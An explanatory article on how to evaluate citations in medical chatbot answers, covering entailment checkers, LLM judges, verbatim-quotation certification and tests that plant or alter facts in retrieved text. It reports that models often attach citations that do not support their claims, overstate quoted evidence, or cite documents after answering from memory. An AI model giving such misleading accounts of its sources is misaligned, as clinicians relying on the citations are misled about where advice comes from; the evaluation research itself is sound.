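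Classifiers also tend to process little text at once. The one in that study compared the claim with a single sentence at a time. If one sentence on a page names nitrofurantoin and the next gives the dose, neither entails the full claim. The biomedical classifier in *Natural Language Processing for Aligning Readings with Learning Objectives* (2026), a study of dental education, could take a longer passage, but its limit of 512 tokens for the premise and hypothesis together is enough for many abstracts and far too little for a guideline.

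An LLM judge receives written instructions, the claim and a much longer source, up to 128,000 tokens in SourceCheckup. It can combine sentences from different parts of a page and generate a reason for its verdict. It can also apply medical knowledge. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that heart injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. Matching this claim with a source that reports raised troponin requires the medical knowledge that troponin is a sign of heart damage. But the same knowledge could lead a judge to accept "five days" because it is a familiar course of treatment, even though the page gives no duration.

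Studies disagree on whether specialised classifiers or general-purpose models are better at judging whether a source supports a medical claim. Wang and colleagues compared several models with doctors' verdicts on whether citations fully supported a statement. The agreement coefficient, where 1 is perfect, was 0.26 for a medical entailment model, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *VerifAI* (2026), however, specialised classifiers significantly outperformed general-purpose models, including GPT-4, on biomedical benchmarks. The studies used different classifiers and test material, so neither result necessarily applies to every system.

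Some newer checkers fall between the two types. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines entailment with a check against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to give a verdict from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and explain it. Their average accuracy on five sets of biomedical claims was about 73%, much the same as GPT-5's, and they cost far less to run.

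### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A model can cite retrieved documents while it writes, or software can look for supporting documents once the answer exists. Wang and colleagues built MedCite to do both. They measured the results with two scores:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations taken together / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement at least partly / all citations

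Unlike SourceCheckup, MedCite combines the documents cited for a statement before judging it, so one paper can support the dose and another the duration. The table shows GPT-4o's results on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with expert answers.

| When the system adds citations | Correct yes/no answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing from retrieved documents | 93% | 54% | 57% |
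| After writing from memory | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| Both while writing and afterwards (MedCite) | 93% | 85% | 84% |

MedCite runs its second search after the answer is written and uses the results only to change the citations, which raised recall from 54% to 85%. A high recall score therefore means that a reader can find support for the advice, but it doesn't show that the model based the advice on that support.

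Better retrieval also improved answers more than citations. In an experiment with the small model Llama-3-8B, ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49%. When the researchers supplied the documents that BioASQ's experts had marked as relevant, accuracy reached 94%, but citation recall rose only to 57% and precision stayed at 43%. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the citation scores, which measure whether the cited sources support an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

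In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) gave four models 500 BioASQ questions, each with three or five retrieved PubMed abstracts, and asked for citations within the answers. An entailment classifier judged that the cited abstract supported the sentence in only 27% to 41% of sentence-citation pairs. The rate fell further when the researchers supplied up to 15 abstracts. Giving the models expert-selected documents improved the answers but didn't substantially improve the citations. Ma and colleagues conclude that the way models cite while writing contributes substantially to the problem.

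Some of the difference between 27% and 85% comes from the scoring rules, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, even though both used BioASQ and PubMed. In MedCite, a sentence that takes its dose from one abstract and its duration from another can get a perfect recall score. In VeriCite, both of its citations would probably fail because neither abstract supports the whole sentence.

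### Newer measurements

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, and the most recent large measurement concerns Google's AI Overviews rather than a chatbot. *Does the Citation Matter?* divided 3,474 medical overviews into 24,060 statements. The cited text supported 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements that the paper's checker could judge. Support was slightly lower for complex questions (46%) than for simple ones (52%), and it did not rise or fall steadily with the question's medical risk.

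Another 4,996 factual statements in the overviews had no citation. Counting them as unsupported would lower the support rate from 47% to 33%. Both figures are reasonable, but the 47% measures how reliable the citations are, while the 33% measures how much of the factual content a reader could verify by following them.

Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 40 medical questions, with both models citing from memory. GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, depending on the reference style, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o. When a citation in one of the five standard styles matched a real article, the article failed to support the claim about as often for GPT-5 (45% to 53%) as for GPT-4o (43% to 56%). At similar rates, an answer with more cited claims contains more unsupported ones.

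When the researchers asked GPT-5 and GPT-4o for PubMed identifiers instead of full references, every identifier matched a real article. But 86% of the articles GPT-5 cited and 96% of those GPT-4o cited did not support the claim, so checking only whether the citations existed would have missed all of these errors.

Jin and colleagues also ran their checker on 57,000 statements from published guidelines, each with a single citation. It found that 54% of the cited articles supported the guideline's statement, within the 47% to 55% range for GPT-5's matched citations. This comparison favours GPT-5 because it leaves out references that matched no article. Guideline writers probably don't miscite nearly half of their sources. The low rate is more likely due to the checker reading only titles and abstracts, while doses, intervals and conditions often appear in the full text. A support rate of about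 50% from abstracts alone is therefore weak evidence that half the citations are bad.

### What the check misses

A claim without a citation can't be checked against a cited source. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information, found that four of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, gave no references unless the user asked for them. All nine gave some when asked. SourceCheckup asks for sources in every question, so its results may make answers look better referenced than those users get when they don't ask. A check of citation pairs, like VeriCite's, doesn't score uncited sentences.

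Paywalls can cause the opposite error, making a supported claim look unsupported. SourceCheckup treats a link as working if the server returns a page with some text, which can be just a login screen. The judge then finds no support, although a doctor with a subscription might find the exact dose. In the preprint, 3.4% of the working links from GPT-4 with web search led to paywalled sites, as did 7.1% of those from GPT-4 without search, so paywalls can explain only a small part of the failures. *Does the Citation Matter?* instead classed statements as indeterminate when the checker couldn't read a cited page, which avoids false alarms but leaves the advice unchecked.

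Advice copied from an unreliable page, such as a stem cell clinic's, also passes a citation check. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links that Microsoft's Copilot cited in answers about dietary supplements. It classed 73% as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites. The classification is rough, since it counted Wikipedia and supplement makers' own sites as verified. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on topics prone to misinformation and found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often.

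Even guidelines sometimes misreport their evidence. Jin and colleagues' checker flagged about 5% of the guideline statements as contradicted by the article they cited. Two annotators examined 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed that 32 were contradicted. According to one guideline, exercise before a knee replacement improves physical function twelve weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over that period. A chatbot that repeated this statement and cited the guideline would pass a citation check, because the check would compare the statement only with the guideline and not with the trial.

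The source may also be sound but unsuitable for the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A page on bladder infections in adults could fully support the nitrofurantoin dose even though the doctor had asked about a child.

Omissions don't lower the score. In the five-claim version of the nitrofurantoin answer, deleting "for five days" would raise the score from 80% to 100%, even though the doctor still needs a duration. Deleting the kidney warning as well would leave the score at 100% and make the answer more dangerous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score perfectly by copying sentences from known sources, and recommend using their measure alongside others. To detect the missing warning, an evaluator needs a list of what the answer should contain,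 like the must-have statements Kim and colleagues used.

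## Checking each claim against an exact quotation

If a chatbot only links to a guideline, the doctor has to find the relevant sentence, which can take longer than they have between patients. The chatbot could instead quote the exact sentence, so that the doctor can compare it with the claim without opening the document. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well fourteen models can supply such quotations.

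The models answered 222 questions about four US guidelines. Three are from the American Heart Association and cover high blood pressure, cholesterol and the prevention of heart disease. The fourth is the American Diabetes Association's standards of care. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions from each of 74 subsections of these guidelines, one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the options with a patient.

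For each question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the relevant guideline sections once, using short summaries of all the sections, and every model received the same text. Differences between models therefore come from writing and quoting rather than searching. In tests, this retrieval method returned about four sections per question and included the subsection the question was based on about 92% of the time. For the other 8%, another section may still have contained the answer.

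Under its instructions, the model had to write two or three short sentences based only on these sections. After each claim, it had to name a section and quote a short passage from it word for word. If the sections contained nothing relevant, it had to say so.

### From claim to certified claim

Software first split each answer into sentences, and an LLM kept those that made a checkable clinical claim. A claim in this study is therefore a whole sentence, which may contain a drug, a dose and a starting date. Each claim then went through three checks:

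1. Does a citation follow the claim? A citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
2. Does the quotation appear in the cited section? A program looks for the exact words. It allows small differences in formatting, and an ellipsis if the remaining fragments appear in the same order in the section.
3. Do the valid quotations support the claim? An LLM judge sees only the question, the claim and the quotations, and chooses between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction.

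The second check catches invented quotations without requiring medical judgement, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or incomplete. The table lists the rates Zhang and colleagues calculated and gives results for two of the models.

| Rate | How it is calculated | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | Claims with a citation / all claims | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Verbatim compliance | Valid quotations / all citations | 97.4% | 100.0% |
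| Claim support, lenient | Claims with at least partial support / claims with a valid quotation | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Claim support, strict | Fully supported claims / claims with a valid quotation | 76.9% | 37.8% |
| Certified claim rate | Fully supported claims / all claims | 75.6% | 37.1% |
| Supported claim rate | (Certified claims + claims whose missing evidence a later search found) / all claims | 92.7% | 85.1% |

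All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations passed, and 99.5% matched the guideline character for character, but most supported only part of the claim. An evaluator who accepted partial support would rate Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 about equally, while one who required full support would rate GPT-5.4 twice as high.

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a valid quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three, all small models, often gave no valid quotation that could be checked for support. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so half of its claims counted as uncited under the study's rule. If each citation could cover up to five preceding claims, the share of its claims with a citation would rise from 50% to 86%. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed the wording of its quotations, and only 69% of them passed.

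Among the larger models, general ability doesn't explain the results well. GPT-5-mini, a small model from an older generation than GPT-5.4, had the highest certified claim rate, at 78.3%. Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all scored between 33% and 37%, close to Opus 5.

### The missing week in the aspirin advice

In one answer, Opus 5 advised counselling a woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. The attached quotation covered the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week, so the claim was only partially supported.

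*Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) supports the week Opus 5 gave. The recommendation itself omits it, but the explanation a page or two later describes trials in which aspirin taken after 12 weeks reduced the risk of preeclampsia. Two later passages also give 12 weeks as the starting point. A second quotation, from one of these passages, would have given the reader the missing evidence.

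The guideline therefore supports the starting week, but the attached quotation doesn't include it. The developer can fix an unquoted detail like this by adding the passage that states it. If the guideline didn't support the detail, the answer would need another source or have to drop it. A doctor who sees only the claim and its quotation has to open the guideline to find out which problem the claim has.

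To separate the two problems, Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing evidence. For each claim that was partially supported because of an added detail, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the claim and all the sections the answering model had received. DeepSeek had to quote passages that supported the whole claim, and a program checked that the quotations were exact. If they passed this check, the claim counted as recovered.

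The search found support in the guidelines for 316 of the 414 Opus 5 claims that had not been certified. The evidence for these claims was in the model's input, but the model did not quote enough of it. The 37.1% certified rate therefore understates the share of Opus 5's claims that the guidelines supported.

### Four ways to go beyond a quotation

Zhang and colleagues sorted the claims that went beyond their quotations into four types. In the table, the aspirin claim is from Opus 5, and the other three are invented to go with passages by Jones and colleagues.

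| Type | What the quotation supports | What the claim makes of it | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 81 mg of aspirin a day to prevent preeclampsia | The same dose, starting from 12 weeks | 347 | 98 |
| Strength inflation | Stopping an ACE inhibitor before major surgery "may be considered" | Patients should stop the drug before major surgery | 40 | 14 |
| Scope inflation | Adding a drug of spironolactone's type in resistant hypertension, if kidney function is adequate | Adding one whenever blood pressure stays high | 9 | 9 |
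| Causal upgrade | Extra blood pressure drugs in some hospital patients are associated with kidney injury | The extra drugs cause kidney injury | 5 | 1 |

Additions are by far the most common, but the rarer types can be just as serious. Resistant hypertension is blood pressure that stays above target despite three suitable drugs, or that takes at least four to control. A doctor who followed the broader claim about spironolactone could give it to a patient with poor kidney function, whose potassium could then rise to a dangerous level. The cautious wording in the surgery example reflects mixed evidence, including a trial of 7,490 patients that found no significant difference between stopping these drugs before surgery and continuing them.

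The counts depend on the judge's instructions. If a claim both overstates one point and adds another, the judge records only the overstatement, so the table undercounts additions. The judge counts scope inflation only if the quotation includes the restriction. If a model starts its quotation just after the words "in adults with uncontrolled resistant hypertension", the judge can't detect that the claim covers too many patients and may certify it.

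The aspirin quotation is cut in a similar way, leaving out the opening words that limit the recommendation to people with hypertension who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy. The judge is allowed to take the patient's condition from the question, so it need not count this omission against the claim. But a doctor who reads only the quotation can't tell who the recommendation covers.

The judge can also be stricter than a specialist. GLM-5.2 gave doses for two statins, the most common type of cholesterol-lowering drug, and wrote that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. Its quotation describes the reductions only as "high-intensity". Cardiologists would recognise this as the usual term for a reduction of at least 50%, but the judge may not use outside knowledge. The doses are more clearly unsupported, because no reader could get them from the quotation.

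### The claims left after the search

Certified and recovered claims account for 560 of the 658 that Opus 5 made. The study's tables show what happened to the other 98.

| Outcome | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 244 | 405 |
| Recovered by the search | 316 | 92 |
| No valid quotation | 13 | 9 |
| Overstated strength, scope or causation | 54 | 24 |
| Addition for which no support was found | 31 | 6 |
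| All claims | 658 | 536 |

The 98 claims make up 14.9% of the total, but that is not the rate at which Opus 5 gave advice without evidence. The 13 claims without a valid quotation had no citation, and nobody searched for support for them. The search also left out the 54 overstatements, although the guidelines may contain firmer wording elsewhere for some of them. Because the search was limited to partially supported claims, it covered only 29 of the 31 additions. The quotations for the other two supported no part of the claim.

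So the search tried and failed to find evidence for 29 of Opus 5's claims (4.4%) and 6 of GPT-5.4's (1.1%). Opus 5 still does worse, but by about three percentage points, compared with 38 for certified claims. If the guideline text supported all 69 Opus 5 claims that the search left out, the model's supported claim rate would be 95.6% instead of 85.1%.

The search may also have accepted passages that weren't sufficient evidence. DeepSeek both found the passages and judged whether they were sufficient, while the program checked only that the quoted words were genuine. The search succeeded for 87% to 98% of the claims it covered, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues compared the support judge with human annotators but don't report doing the same for the recovered claims. If one in ten of the recoveries for Opus 5 were wrong, the number of claims with missing evidence would roughly double,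 from 29 to about 61. As with MedCite's citations, a recovered passage doesn't prove that the model took the detail from it.

### Longer claims and the choice of passage

Opus 5 writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which accounts for part of the gap between them. The table shows the share of claims that were fully supported, among those with a valid quotation.

| Length of the claim | GPT-5.4 | Opus 5 |
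|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 81.0% of 195 | 59.3% of 108 |
| 25–34 words | 76.4% of 178 | 42.6% of 202 |
| 35 words or more | 72.1% of 154 | 28.1% of 335 |

Length clearly matters for Opus 5, but even its shortest claims were fully supported less often than GPT-5.4's longest ones. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, about 45% of its claims would have been fully supported instead of 37.8%, closing about 7 points of the 39-point gap between the two models. For GPT-5-mini, 79% of claims of 35 words or more were fully supported, about the same as for its shorter claims.

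The amount of quoted text doesn't explain much either. Opus 5 attached an average of 1.6 quotations of 176 characters to each claim, and GPT-5.4 attached 1.7 of 150 characters, which comes to about 285 and 260 characters of evidence per claim. Opus 5's claims were 23% longer, so its quotations had more to support, but it probably also chose passages that left out more of the details. In the aspirin answer, a few words from the explanation would have helped more than a longer extract from the recommendation.

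### A stricter instruction

Part of the problem may be the instruction to provide "a SHORT verbatim passage". A model that followed this instruction could easily cut off the condition or the date. Zhang and colleagues therefore reran all the models and changed only this instruction, asking for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes".

The quotations became 27% longer on average. Strict claim support rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. The certified claim rate rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, at 88.6%.

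These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the comparison uses the first of three runs with the original instruction, which was the lowest for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 5. Compared with the three-run averages, the gain would be about 13 points instead of 17 for Opus 5, which averaged 41.2%, and about 10 instead of 13 for GPT-5.4, which averaged 78.4%. Even so, changing one sentence in the prompt had a larger effect than the difference in claim length.

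The stricter instruction made the weakest model, GPT-4.1-mini, perform worse. It attached a valid quotation to only 21% of its claims, down from 36%, and its certified rate fell from 13.2% to 8.3%. Even with this instruction, 46% of Opus 5's claims still weren't certified. A developer who wanted every detail covered would need another step, such as a second search that adds missing quotations before the answer reaches the user. MedCite improved its citations with a similar second search.

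### Favourable questions

All of these results come from questions that the guidelines answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as close to a best case and expect performance could be worse when the evidence is missing, as it is for many monitoring questions. If a model supplies a monitoring interval from memory because the guideline gives none, searching the guideline cannot find it.

Like SourceCheckup, the study gives a model no credit for saying that the guidelines contain no answer, because the LLM that selects claims discards such statements. The certified claim rate therefore doesn't measure whether a model abstains when it should.

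The questions were synthetic. Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions written with the same prompts. One approved all of them, and the other suggested rewording five. All four guidelines concern diabetes or the heart and blood vessels, so the subject matter was narrower than in everyday practice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one of the fourteen models under evaluation, and it also chose the sections, selected the claims, judged the support and searched for missing evidence. But its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators, and GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead of Opus 5 when two other models acted as judge.

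### Exact quotations and correct advice

A claim can match its quotation and still conflict with other guidance. According to *Redefining the Roles of Aspirin across the Spectrum of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a national panel on preventive care, recommends the 81 mg dose of aspirin after 12 weeks of pregnancy for women at high risk of preeclampsia. But *Preeclampsia Screening* reports that international bodies, including the International Society for the Study of Hypertension in Pregnancy, recommend 100 to 150 mg a day, started before 16 weeks. Because the judge compares the claim only with the quotation, it would certify the 81 mg dose in any country.

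An outdated quotation can also count against current advice. The 2017 edition of the blood pressure guideline advised that ACE inhibitors or a related class of drugs "may be considered" for people with diabetes, hypertension and albuminuria (protein in the urine). In the 2025 edition, Jones and colleagues recommend these drugs once albuminuria reaches 30 mg/g, and give the recommendation their strongest class. If a chatbot says the drugs are recommended for a patient above that level, the judge should mark the claim as strength inflation when given the 2017 quotation, even though the claim matches current guidance.

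## Testing whether retrieved text shaped the advice

An exact quotation shows that a guideline contains the advice, but not that the model took the advice from it. A model that learned in training that a blood test should be repeated after three months may give that interval whatever the search returns. If a retrieved page happens to agree, the model can cite it, and the citation will pass a check of whether the page supports the advice.

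A doctor who has just read the supporting sentence may not care where the model got the interval, but the source matters more when the guideline changes. If the new edition recommends six months instead of three, a chatbot that relies on retrieved text should update its advice, while one that relies on memory may still recommend three months and cite the new edition.

### Citations attached afterwards

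Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this second pattern post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer from memory and then finds a document to cite. For example, a model that can already name Germany's capital may cite a page about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin". They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document influenced the statement. Lewis and colleagues used "faithfulness" for support alone.

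Researchers tested for unfaithful citations by taking short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, and adding each phrase to a different document. When they asked again, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if they had picked it at random, and in 57% if the model had previously rated it relevant but not cited it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the result as up to 57% of citations in current systems, but the figure comes from one model and measures how often it cited a document containing a planted phrase, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

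Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

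They also added a control that the original test lacked:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these without planting, so the 79% to 90% that it cited somewhere in its answer after planting do not show that planting attracted citations. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero. Planting led to a citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

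Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original phrase. Counting the same way might raise the highest of these rates to about 25%, so most of the gap from 57% probably comes from the different model and set-up. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of Qwen that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly more faithful, which makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on which passage an answer cites.

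The planting test shows how easily planted text can change a citation, but it can't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong one.

### References for a tumour board

*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in a study of cancer treatment. Molecular tumour boards are panels of specialists who recommend treatment based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumour. The study's system retrieved PubMed articles on a patient's cancer and mutation, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, then wrote a recommendation with references.

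In 40 responses, 76% of the references matched a PubMed article exactly, and the researchers could find no match for 17%. Board members judged 87% of the traceable articles irrelevant to the case. One response cited a 1999 paper on the crystal structure of the protein RhoA as evidence on resistance to a group of cancer drugs. Even so, 32% of the recommendations matched the board's own, and another 16% were plausible alternatives.

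Berman and colleagues conclude that the references did not align directly with the text and that model memory played a significant role. Mismatched references make that explanation reasonable but don't prove it. A weak model may use an article and cite it badly, and an irrelevant article can still push a recommendation in the wrong direction. More direct evidence comes from the search record and from changing what the model receives.

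### Reading the search log

A search log can rule out some explanations without a new experiment. When developers use a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, they can see a log of what the model did. According to OpenAI's documentation, the log records each search, usually with its query, and each time the model opens a page or looks for text within one. Developers can also request a list of every web address the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

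Suppose the answer recommends a repeat test in three months and cites a guideline. An evaluator can work through the log in order:

1. Check whether the model searched. If it didn't, the interval came from memory or from the user's own message.
2. Read the first query. If it already contains "three months" and the user didn't mention an interval, the model supplied it before seeing any results.
3. Look for the cited page among the addresses. If it is missing, this search did not supply the reference.
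4. Open the page and look for the interval, bearing in mind that the page may have changed since the search.

Even if the log passes all four checks, the model may have opened the right page and still answered from memory.

### Removing the passages

The second test removes a passage and repeats the question. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a formula for the effect:

effect of a passage = P(advice with the passage) − P(advice without it)

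The evaluator needs several answers under each condition, each in a new chat, because the same input can produce different answers. In this invented example, a chatbot answers twenty times with the guideline passage and twenty times without it.

| Advice | With the passage | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test in three months | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Stop the drug if potassium exceeds 6.0 mmol/L | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 |

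The potassium threshold clearly depends on the passage. The model usually gives the three-month interval even without the passage, and with so few answers the difference of 0.15 could be due to chance. The studies that compared answers with and without a guideline tested the effect of removing whole documents.

The model may have used a passage even if removing it has little effect on the advice. If the passage and what the model learned in training both give an interval of three months, either may be enough to produce that answer. Removing the passage also has little effect if another retrieved passage gives the same interval, so the evaluator should remove every passage that contains it.

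### Changing three months to five

Altering a fact avoids this problem because memory and the passage then give different answers. Suppose a guideline recommends a repeat test after three months, and the model gives the same answer without the guideline. The evaluator changes "three" to "five" everywhere in the passage, including any table or summary, and changes nothing else. Five months works better than six because few real guidelines are likely to use it, so the model is unlikely to give it by coincidence. The evaluator then asks the question again in a new chat.

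| Answer after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Five months | The passage determined the interval |
| Three months, citing the passage | The interval came from memory or an unaltered passage, and the citation is wrong |
| Three months, noting that the passage gives five | The model used the passage but preferred another source or its memory |
| "Three to five months" | The model combined two sources of information |
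| Six months | Neither the passage nor the model's usual answer explains the interval |
| No interval | The model missed the sentence or withheld the detail |

An evaluator who repeats this with many facts can calculate:

share of altered facts followed = altered facts that the answers adopt / altered facts tested

If the evaluator alters 40 facts and the answers adopt 26 of the altered values, the share adopted is 65%. The test should include only facts that the model reports correctly from the original passage. Otherwise, a model that fails to find a fact in the passage will look as if it relied on memory. As in the planting test, the evaluator should also check how often the model gives the altered value when the passage is unaltered.

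If a model's advice follows a high share of the altered facts, the retrieved text is shaping the advice, but the advice may still be unsafe. A model that follows every altered fact will also follow a typing error or a misleading web page. The most useful answer for a clinician may be one that points out the conflict between the retrieved text and other information, so an evaluator should count those answers separately.

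### Altered doses and altered treatments

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran the alteration test on 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses. They multiplied each dose in the source by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The source gave 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the source.

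| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The original document corrected GPT-4o's mistake, but a moderately altered version led it to give an excessive dose. An evaluator who tested only the 300 mg version would have concluded that the model ignores its sources. Across all subjects, models followed extreme alterations less often than small ones, and they followed the text more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models rely more on memory when a passage is less plausible. The share of altered facts that a model follows therefore depends on which alterations the evaluator chooses.

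When the model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models adopted its answer about 90% of the time. These 2024 models are now old, but the results show why an evaluator should test both situations. A model that always ignored the text would get a perfect score on the altered documents but could not apply a new guideline.

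More recent medical studies also find that models follow bad evidence. In *HealthContradict* (2025), an incorrect document lowered the accuracy of Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, by 21.6 percentage points compared with answers from memory. When models received one correct and one incorrect document, accuracy differed by 5.9 points between the two orders in one comparison. An alteration test with several passages should therefore vary their order.

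In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) altered trial reports more drastically, replacing the treatment in both the question and the evidence with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the treatment raised or lowered an outcome. The models mostly answered as if the evidence were genuine, even when the treatment was heroin or mustard gas. One model's reasoning described a SIM card as a flat and "possibly absorbable" material. For every model, instructions to be sceptical raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

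These results seem to conflict with *ClashEval*, where implausible doses often failed to change the answer, but the tasks differ. Mo and colleagues asked the models to judge the results of particular trials, and a model is unlikely to have learned a competing result for a SIM card. For a question about the maximum dose of olanzapine, the model has a learned answer that can compete with the document. The same model may therefore rely mainly on retrieved text for one kind of clinical question and on its training for another.

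### Partial updates

The interval in the three-month example can be marked as followed or not followed, but a real revision often changes several details. A guideline might lengthen the interval only for patients with normal kidney function, and a model could adopt the new interval but omit that restriction.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real changes to guideline recommendations, 76 of them about monitoring. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. An LLM judge recorded whether each answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included the whole revision. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected 98.0% of the changes but included the whole revision for only 77.9%.

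An incomplete answer can still be correct, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were. But two clinicians checked 300 answers from the small model Qwen3-4B and found 144 incomplete, 61 of which were also clinically incorrect. An evaluator who looked only for the new interval would miss these errors.

Old advice in these answers doesn't prove that the model relied on memory, because the old recommendation was also in its input. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully included the revision rose only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Most of the incomplete answers therefore had some problem other than outdated content, such as a missing condition or the wrong strength of recommendation.

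### Looking for disagreement between answers

Some methods for finding unreliable advice don't use any source. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) credits the method to Farquhar and colleagues (2024).

Software first groups the answers by meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, two answers belong together if each entails the other. "Repeat in three months" and "test again after three months" would form one group. "Repeat in three months" and "repeat in three to six months" would not, because the range doesn't entail the exact interval. The software then calculates:

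*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose a chatbot answers ten times. Six answers recommend 3 months, three recommend 6 months, and one recommends 12 months.

| Interval | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Six months | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Twelve months | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

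The entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), on a scale from 0 for ten identical answers to ln 10, or about 2.30, for ten different ones. A developer could warn the user or withhold the interval when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 90 entailment checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes a way to estimate the entropy with 41% fewer answers on average.

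Semantic entropy misses consistent errors because it measures only disagreement among answers. If the model learned an outdated interval so well that all ten answers repeat it, the entropy is 0. The method is designed to detect confabulation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as answers that are arbitrary or inconsistent from one attempt to the next. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) notes that models can also hallucinate with high certainty. Setting the temperature to zero would make almost any error look consistent.

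Good advice can also have high entropy. If a guideline recommends testing every three to six months, some answers may give three months and others six, and both fall within the range. The score can't show which answers a source supports.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows. But when Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested an adapted version on Llama-3.3-70B's long answers to HealthBench questions in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, its AUC, the chance of scoring a random hallucinated item above a random supported one, was only 0.60.

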